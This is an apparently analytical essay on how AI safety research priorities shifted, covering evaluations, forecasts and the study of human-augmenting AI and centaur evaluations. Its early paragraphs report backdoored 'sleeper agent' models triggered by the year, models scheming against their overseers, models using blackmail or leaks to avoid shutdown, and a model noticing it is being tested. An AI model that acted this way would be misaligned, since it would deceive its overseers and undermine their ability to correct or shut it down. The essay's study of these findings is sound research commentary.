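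Governments and companies then gave people more reasons to work on evaluations. At a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, according to the MIRI newsletter that announced its team's departure. A company that promises to act when a model crosses a threshold needs a test that shows when one has. Official demand therefore explains much of the later growth in evaluations, but it can't explain the changes in attention to agent foundations or interpretability.

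Experiments on deceptive behaviour depended more on what safety researchers already feared. In 2020, Hubinger was at MIRI, mentoring a younger researcher who wrote about whether ordinary training would produce deceptive models. By January 2024 he was at Anthropic and had led *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers deliberately trained language models to misbehave. One model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Hubinger had worried about deceptive models for years, and he now had models capable enough to demonstrate a version of the problem.

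Other groups soon looked for deception in models they hadn't trained to deceive. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported scheming in five of the six leading models it tested, after giving them goals and putting them in situations where deceiving their overseers would help. In June 2025 Anthropic put 16 models into simulated companies, and some used blackmail or leaks to avoid being shut down. The situations were artificial, and experimenters may read too much into such behaviour, as people once did with signing apes. But researchers could only observe this behaviour once models were capable enough to produce it.

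A fairly small group of researchers had feared deception for years and began running experiments on it once the models made that possible. Both the fear and the models were necessary, since other machine learning researchers had the same models and mostly studied something else. Newcomers played a smaller part in the shift toward studying deception than they did in interpretability, at least in mainstream venues, since papers on deception are still rare at the main conferences.

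Better models have since made some tests less informative. In May 2026 Anthropic described a method that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. It indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. Evaluators who watch only behaviour could miss this, which gives them a new reason to care about interpretability. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* similarly argues for combining interpretability with behavioural tests, because it can catch some things they miss, although neither is likely to provide near-certainty.

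### How much time is left

Forecasts can change which projects seem worth starting even if nobody changes their mind about the methods. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most MIRI researchers, the median forecast for general intelligence was nine years away. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published a forecast with much shorter timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave even odds of its arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

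A simple calculation shows how such a change affects a research plan. Suppose that powerful AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, and that a project is useful only if it finishes before that AI arrives.

| Even odds of powerful AI within | Six-month project finishes first | Three-year project finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| Nine years | 96% | 79% |
| One year | 71% | 12.5% |

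If nine years remain, the three-year project is the better choice as long as its results would be worth at least 1.2 times as much as the short project's. If one year remains, they would have to be worth almost six times as much. A researcher who comes to expect less time could therefore drop agent foundations without thinking any less of it.

A revision from November 2026 is too recent to have influenced published research, but researchers have described how earlier forecasts affected them. MIRI cited the deadline when it gave up its 2017 programme and again when it parted with the agent foundations team. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, told *Big Picture AI Safety* that testing models from the outside might get "up to 85% of what we need". She said people hoped interpretability would provide the rest, "but I don't think we necessarily have the time". She wanted more effort to go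 into evaluations.

Cotra and MIRI's leaders both thought time was short, but Cotra wanted quicker research and MIRI wanted governments to halt AI development. Short forecasts can lead people to drop slow projects, but what they do instead depends on what they believe about alignment and about governments. The effects of forecasts are also hard to separate from those of technical opportunities, because the release of GPT-4 shortened many people's forecasts and gave them a better model to experiment on.

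Forecasts that human-level AI would arrive soon explain what committed safety researchers did, above all at MIRI, better than they explain the growth of experiments across the field. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, the median forecast for human-level AI was 2047. Newcomers from the same broad field wrote most of the additional safety papers over the next two years, and few of them can have taken up the work because they expected human-level AI by 2027.

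Short forecasts might even revive theoretical work. The calculation above assumes people will work at their usual speed, but AI systems have now proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. If they can do the same for logical uncertainty, a programme that once needed ten years might need a few months. Somebody would still have to decide which theorems would make a real system safer, and Open Philanthropy's reviewer doubted that part of MIRI's approach in 2017.

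## Does AI research neglect systems that augment people, and if so why?

Human-augmenting AI is AI that its makers judge by how much better people perform with it. Building it is nearly as old an aim as building AI that works alone. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that he hoped people would use computers much as a mathematician uses an AI system when she decides which theorems matter and leaves the system to prove them. Several economists and computer scientists complain that researchers have neglected human-augmenting AI. They have good evidence about how researchers test AI, but much weaker evidence about what researchers work on.

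### Matching people or extending them

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could imitate a person so well that a questioner couldn't tell the two apart. Five years later, John McCarthy and colleagues proposed the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that gave AI its name. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes their hope of making machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans, and improve themselves". A machine could pass Turing's test or meet the Dartmouth goal without helping anyone work better.

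In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider described tracking how he spent the hours he counted as work in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures, after which he could see what they meant in a few seconds. He also noticed that his choice of what to attempt depended, to an embarrassing extent, on which clerical work was feasible. Licklider hoped he wasn't typical. If he was, better tools would change which problems scientists took on as well as how fast they solved them.

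In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), J. C. R. Licklider wanted people to set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the searching, calculating and plotting in between. He contrasted this with systems that were meant to be fully automatic but fell short, where the people who remained were "there more to help than to be helped".

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had a similar aim. He wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) for the US Air Force's research office. In a later version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purposes, and solve it.

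### Licklider gets a budget

On 1 October 1962 Licklider became director of the Information Processing Techniques Office at ARPA, the US defence department's research agency. His initial budget was $10 million a year, according to History of Information's *Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office*. No other federal agency had a bigger budget for computer research, as Kita (2003) notes in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, and Licklider divided the money among only a handful of organisations. Eight of the first nine organisations the office funded, in 1963, were connected with time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once.

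In his 1960 paper, Licklider listed time-sharing among the things that had to exist before people and computers could think together. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so it had to serve other people in the meantime. Two years later, he could make time-sharing a condition of funding. *Project MAC*, a page from DARPA's own history, describes the agency's large time-sharing project at MIT as based on his vision. According to DARPA, the agency (then called ARPA) also paid for the experiment in which Engelbart invented the computer mouse.

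This is one of the better examples of a belief setting an agenda, because Licklider published the belief before he had the money. But ARPA had begun its computing programme in 1961, before he arrived. It wanted research on military command and control, and the Air Force had an expensive computer it no longer needed. Licklider's beliefs help explain how he spent a budget that existed because of military demand. Time-sharing also appealed to people who only wanted cheaper computing, so some of the work on it would probably have happened without him.

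Licklider funded AI as well as augmentation. The encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* credits his time at the office with shaping research agendas in AI, time-sharing, graphics and, later, networking.

### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the balance has since tipped too far towards imitation. The argument of Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, has four premises:

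1. A machine that can do a worker's job makes her easier to replace, so she loses bargaining power. A machine that lets her do something new leaves her indispensable.
2. Economic power brings political power. Nobody can take the knowledge in a worker's head and sell it, but a company can own the knowledge in a model. People who have lost their bargaining power would then struggle to insist on a share of the wealth.
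3. Augmentation creates more value than automation, because most economic value comes from new goods and services.
4. Technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate anyway.

He concludes that society could get stuck in a state where most people have no power and no means of regaining it.

To support the claim about value, Brynjolfsson imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated all their jobs. They would have had leisure, free clay pots and automated bloodletting, but no modern medicine. He also cites an estimate that 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is a good argument against automating only what people already do, but it is less convincing against AI that can do research alone, which might invent the new medicines too.

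Brynjolfsson's account of technologists' incentives bears most directly on research agendas. Copying a human ability is an attractive project because people already do the task, so it must be possible and useful. Professors can also easily assign it to a graduate student. Prestige may matter too. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson contrasted "strong AI", which aims at human-level ability, with "weak AI", which builds machines that help people. Brynjolfsson finds it unsurprising that many of the brightest researchers preferred strong AI. That is plausible, but the labels alone don't show how many researchers would have chosen differently under other names.

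Labour is the biggest cost in almost every business's budget, and a manager can easily test a machine that takes over one known task. Policymakers encourage automation by taxing work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on income from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and that hardly anyone has tested it. It attributes automation to economic incentives rather than to Turing. Brynjolfsson blames incentives too, so the two disagree less about causes than they seem to. The complaint about vagueness is more serious. Brynjolfsson presents Amazon as augmentation because it reinvented the bookshop instead of giving it robot cashiers. Customers got far more choice, but a cashier whose shop closed is unlikely to have felt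 augmented. A tool can also automate one task and so augment the person who does the rest of the job. Brynjolfsson's example is AI that reads mammograms, one of a radiologist's 27 tasks.

### What solo tests leave out

Researchers tend to improve whatever their benchmarks measure. *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) argues that current evaluations commonly test systems with no people involved, and that this directs the field towards replacing people. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case and lists abilities that most benchmarks don't reward, such as asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty and helping the user learn.

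An AI that performs better alone can make a team perform worse. Kulveit and colleagues cite a finding by Bansal and others that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, because people may struggle to predict when it will be wrong. For example, one program might misread 10 per cent of an office's forms, scattered at random, while another misreads 12 per cent, all of them handwritten. The first would score higher on a benchmark that tests each program alone. But a clerk can catch nearly all of the second program's mistakes by checking the handwritten forms, whereas she would have to check every form to catch the first program's.

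Automatic scoring can also overstate how useful the work is to the people who receive it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of software projects to review AI-written code that an automatic grader had scored. After adjustment for the maintainers' strictness, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. METR adjusted for strictness because the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of a set of human-written changes that projects had adopted.

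These findings show that benchmarks that test AI working alone miss things people care about. Such benchmarks probably also push researchers towards automation, but this claim rests mostly on argument. Developers might instead be building AI that works alone because they want to sell it, and choosing benchmarks to match.

### How to score a team

As an alternative, Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI system do a task together. *AI should not be an imitation game*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, explains that the organisers specify who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. They may also keep transcripts to find out why a team failed.

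The team's score is Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The model's solo score is f(K, 0), and the person's is f(0, L). For example, Y could be the percentage of errors that accountants find in a company's books in 30 minutes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant alone, f(0, 30) | 50 | 50 |
| Model alone, f(K, 0) | 80 | 60 |
| Accountant with model, f(K, 30) | 82 | 88 |
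| What the model adds to the accountant | 32 | 38 |
| What the accountant adds to the model | 2 | 28 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank A first, but the accountants should choose B. Each minute of an accountant's time adds about 0.9 points on average with B and less than 0.1 with A, perhaps because B marks the entries it is unsure about. If Brynjolfsson is right about bargaining power, accountants who work with B will find it easier to ask for a raise.

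The last row would be a bad target on its own, because a developer could raise it by making the model perform worse when it works alone. The team score avoids that problem, but a model that found 95 per cent of errors alone would top the team leaderboard if the accountants simply accepted its answers. So a centaur evaluation favours augmentation only as long as people can improve on the model's answers.

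In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 45 programmers. Each did two tasks with an AI coding assistant and two without. They solved 28 of 90 tasks with the assistant (31 per cent) and 17 of 90 without it (19 per cent). The AI alone solved 0.67 per cent of a larger set of tasks.

Programmers with the assistant did 12 points better than programmers alone and 30 points better than the AI alone. The 30-point gap is largely a result of task selection, because Luo and colleagues kept only tasks that leading models almost always failed. It is therefore weak evidence about whether programming in general needs people. The 12-point gain is more informative because the same people worked with and without the assistant. However, they were all students and recent graduates who regularly used coding assistants, so they may have been out of practice at working without one. The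 forum post *cyborg evals* argues that this is now a general problem, because almost all software engineers depend on language models and few can still provide a fair unaided baseline.

About half of the programmers adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed, so the AI supplied ideas as well as clerical help, which isn't how Licklider had imagined the work would be divided. The study used models available in July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect AI to eventually solve some of the tasks alone.

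### The best worker and the best assistant

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model that does a job best also gives the best help, using seven realistic work tasks. In the automation test, each model did the task itself. In the augmentation test, it wrote guidance for a weaker "worker", which then did the task. A panel of language models compared the results in pairs without knowing which was which, and the team repeated everything ten times.

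On five of the seven tasks, the model that was best at automation was not the best at augmentation. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because if four models had competed and the two rankings were unrelated, the winners would differ on about five tasks on average, and on more if there were more models. The rankings were modestly correlated, so being good at a job helps a model assist with it, but only a little.

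The guidance often made the worker perform worse. On three tasks, the unaided worker ranked above every assisted worker. Averaged over all the tasks, only one model's guidance was better than no guidance.

The benchmark is good evidence that a model's solo ability is a poor guide to the quality of its written instructions, but the workers were language models, which limits what can be concluded about human augmentation. A weak model may follow bad advice that an experienced person would ignore. People can also ask what the advice means, but they get bored, and they trust or distrust AI for reasons that a model may not share. Somebody would have to repeat the benchmark with human workers to find out whether the same models do best.

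### Patents, start-ups and actual use

To say that research neglects augmentation, one would want to know what share of research goes to it. The available figures measure related things.

Constantinides and Quercia's *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) draws on an analysis of 24,758 AI patents filed over about a decade, and reports that the vast majority were better suited to replacing people than to collaborating with them. The patents mostly targeted tasks that people do individually, and few targeted collaborative work. But this is a rough way to recognise automation, because AI can also augment someone working individually, as a coding assistant does for a programmer. Patents also reflect what companies want to protect, so researchers in human–computer interaction, the field that inherited much of Licklider's programme, may do a great deal of work on augmentation that never leads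 to a patent. The paper reports that patents cite 13.4 per cent of publications from that field's main venues, compared with 25 per cent in fields such as computer vision.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) compared what start-ups build with what workers want in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. They surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks, and asked AI experts which tasks AI could already do. When they matched companies backed by the investor Y Combinator to these tasks, 41 per cent of the matches were with tasks that workers had little desire to automate. Whether that is a lot depends on how many of the tasks workers felt this way about. If it was half, about 50 per cent of the matches would be with such tasks even if companies ignored workers' wishes.

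In the same survey, the most common answer in 45.2 per cent of occupations was an equal partnership with AI. Shao and colleagues describe this as the level workers desire, but the question asked how much collaboration would be needed to do the task effectively. Workers also welcomed automation for 46.1 per cent of tasks, mainly to free up time for more valuable work, so a developer who automates a task isn't necessarily acting against them.

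Usage data suggest the opposite of the patent data. Kulveit and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its index of how people use its models, classed 52 per cent of tasks as augmenting, up from 47 per cent in 2025. People can use a system as a partner even if its makers designed and tested it to work alone.

None of these adequately measures how researchers divide their effort. Researchers could measure it by taking a random sample of AI papers and recording whether the evaluation included people doing a task with the system, and whether the paper compared them with people working without it. A paper that calls its system "human-centred" but tests it without people would then count as research on systems that work alone.

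### Cost and commercial demand

If researchers do neglect augmentation, one simple explanation is that studies with people take far more time and money than automated benchmarks. Their results also vary with the participants' skill, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that many machine learning teams have little experience designing experiments. These difficulties affect even people who want to measure augmentation. CentaurBench replaced human workers with models, and the Lab, which has promoted centaur evaluations since 2025, says its own are still in preparation.

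Kulveit and colleagues think the cost of human studies is manageable. They suggest automated tests for basic screening, simulated people for quick comparisons, and real participants only for systems close to release, though they admit that simulated people probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and bias. They also propose shared platforms and a first benchmark built from real software problems, which would compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI either in real time or in turns. If cost is what holds researchers back, they should quickly start using such a platform once someone else pays for it, and if they don't, they probably weren't very interested.

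The AI researchers Bo and colleagues surveyed said they valued human studies more than they practised them. This is some reason to think that the cost of such studies, more than lack of interest, explains any neglect of systems that augment people.

Commercial demand explains any neglect of augmentation less well than Brynjolfsson's argument implies. Employers want to save on wages, but companies also make money by selling assistants. Luo and colleagues cite a figure of more than 20 million users for one of these, GitHub Copilot. This demand should encourage research on augmentation, but the effect may be weaker than expected because a company can improve a model on benchmarks that test it working alone and then sell it as an assistant, which customers will often find more helpful anyway.

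Constantinides and Quercia offer four explanations: augmentation is hard to design, research on human–computer interaction has had little influence on industry, automation serves employers' short-term interests, and automation fits the worldview of the people who file patents, mostly men, who tend to value efficiency and control. Only the last explanation concerns shared beliefs. Evidence that women's patents focus less on automation would strengthen it.

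### Are teams actually better?

Researchers would also have a good reason to avoid augmentation if teams of people and AI did worse than AI alone, as they have in some recent studies. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes an experiment with adverts for beauty products. Adverts created entirely by AI got 19 per cent more clicks, while adverts that people created and AI edited did worse than those people made without AI. In another test, of legal research, lawyers scored 69 per cent and four AI systems scored between 74 and 78 per cent, but nobody tested lawyers working with the AI.

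According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human–AI collaboration, human–AI teams tend to fail at making judgements and succeed at creating things. The advertising study is an exception, since making an advert is creative work. The success that the review praises most is a psychology project in which researchers trained a model called Centaur on a huge set of choices that people had made in experiments. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but their own theory did not, and used these cases to improve the theory, without the model making any decisions for them. The improved theory predicted as well as the model, and people could still understand it.

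People often make poor judgements when using AI because they don't know when to trust it. Constantinides and Quercia describe an experiment in which an AI tool was at least as accurate as nearly two thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses. They often overruled its confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones.

Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, a model does so 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on 56 per cent of cases, both be wrong on 6 per cent, and disagree on the other 38 per cent.

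| How they settle disagreements | Correct overall |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 75% |
| Always follow the model | 80% |
| Pick the right answer three times in four | 84.5% |

Although the doctor is less accurate than the model, the two together can be more accurate than the model alone if she or somebody else settles at least 64 per cent of their disagreements correctly. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports that adding people's judgements to those of language models improved accuracy on a task where the models had already surpassed people. A formula combined the judgements, weighting each by how confident the person or model was, so people made the decisions more accurate without being in charge of them.

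The order in which a person and an AI work can matter as much as the abilities of either. In a study of diagnosis that Kahn describes, the best results came when ChatGPT gave the first opinion and doctors saw it before giving theirs. When the doctors went first, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone. Anyone who had tested only that order would have concluded that doctors and AI shouldn't work together.

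These results don't explain much of the past neglect, because researchers were testing AI alone long before it could beat a team at law or advertising. They may discourage research on augmentation in future. The neglect could also be part of the reason people and AI work poorly together, if developers have spent years training models to score well on their own and very little time making the models' advice easy to judge.

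### The safety argument

Some safety researchers want more augmentation because they expect it to keep people in control. Kulveit and several co-authors had earlier described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy and government as both come to depend on them less. An AI industry that measured its success by what people achieve would have a reason to keep them involved. People who understand the work are also better placed to notice when an AI system does something they didn't intend.

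Safety researchers already test people and models together when they worry about misuse. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they compare how far people get with the model and without it. Kulveit and colleagues would like developers to measure benefits in the same way.

Putting a person in charge does not by itself give her control. If she approves 200 recommendations a day and can't tell the good ones from the bad, she adds little except that she can be held responsible for mistakes. The radiologists had the final say and used it badly. The safety argument therefore depends on tools that improve people's judgement. One example is Transluce's Docent, which helps people find strange behaviour in the very long logs that AI agents produce.

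Safety donors and ordinary science funders have both paid for work on systems that augment people. Open Philanthropy supported Ought, a non-profit that wanted to use AI to improve human reasoning and built Elicit, an assistant for finding and summarising research papers. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start organisations that reduce large-scale risks, ran a fellowship on AI for human reasoning. The Czech Science Foundation, a public research funder, supported the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Total spending would be hard to calculate because the same tool can count as safety research, scientific software or an ordinary product. A tool that helps people read papers faster will also help people trying to make AI more capable.

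### Augmentation as a passing stage

Licklider doubted that the partnership would last. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things in the distant future, but expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main advances together. An Air Force study had estimated that machines could do much military thinking alone by 1980. By Licklider's estimate, that left 5 years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

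Chess has already been through a similar interim. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people teamed up with programs. At first the people handled strategy and the computers handled tactics. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts that as the programs improved, people increasingly became "quality control", checking that the computer's moves fitted their plans. Law may be changing in the same way. A litigator told Kahn that AI now writes first drafts of legal memos at his firm, and junior lawyers check them.

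Defenders of augmentation can accept that the partnership between people and AI will be temporary and still think augmentation is worth working on. Before it ends, people will make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, including how to test it and whether to release it, and augmentation could help them. The partnership could also have lasting effects if people use it to solve problems in alignment.

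People may also want to keep some decisions after they have stopped being the best at making them, much as voters don't hand elections over to political scientists. But a company that pays someone to check decisions she can no longer improve will have higher expenses than a rival that doesn't, so laws or customers would have to make up the difference. Customers might sometimes do so, since people in the advertising experiment who learned that AI had made an advert were almost a third less likely to buy the product.
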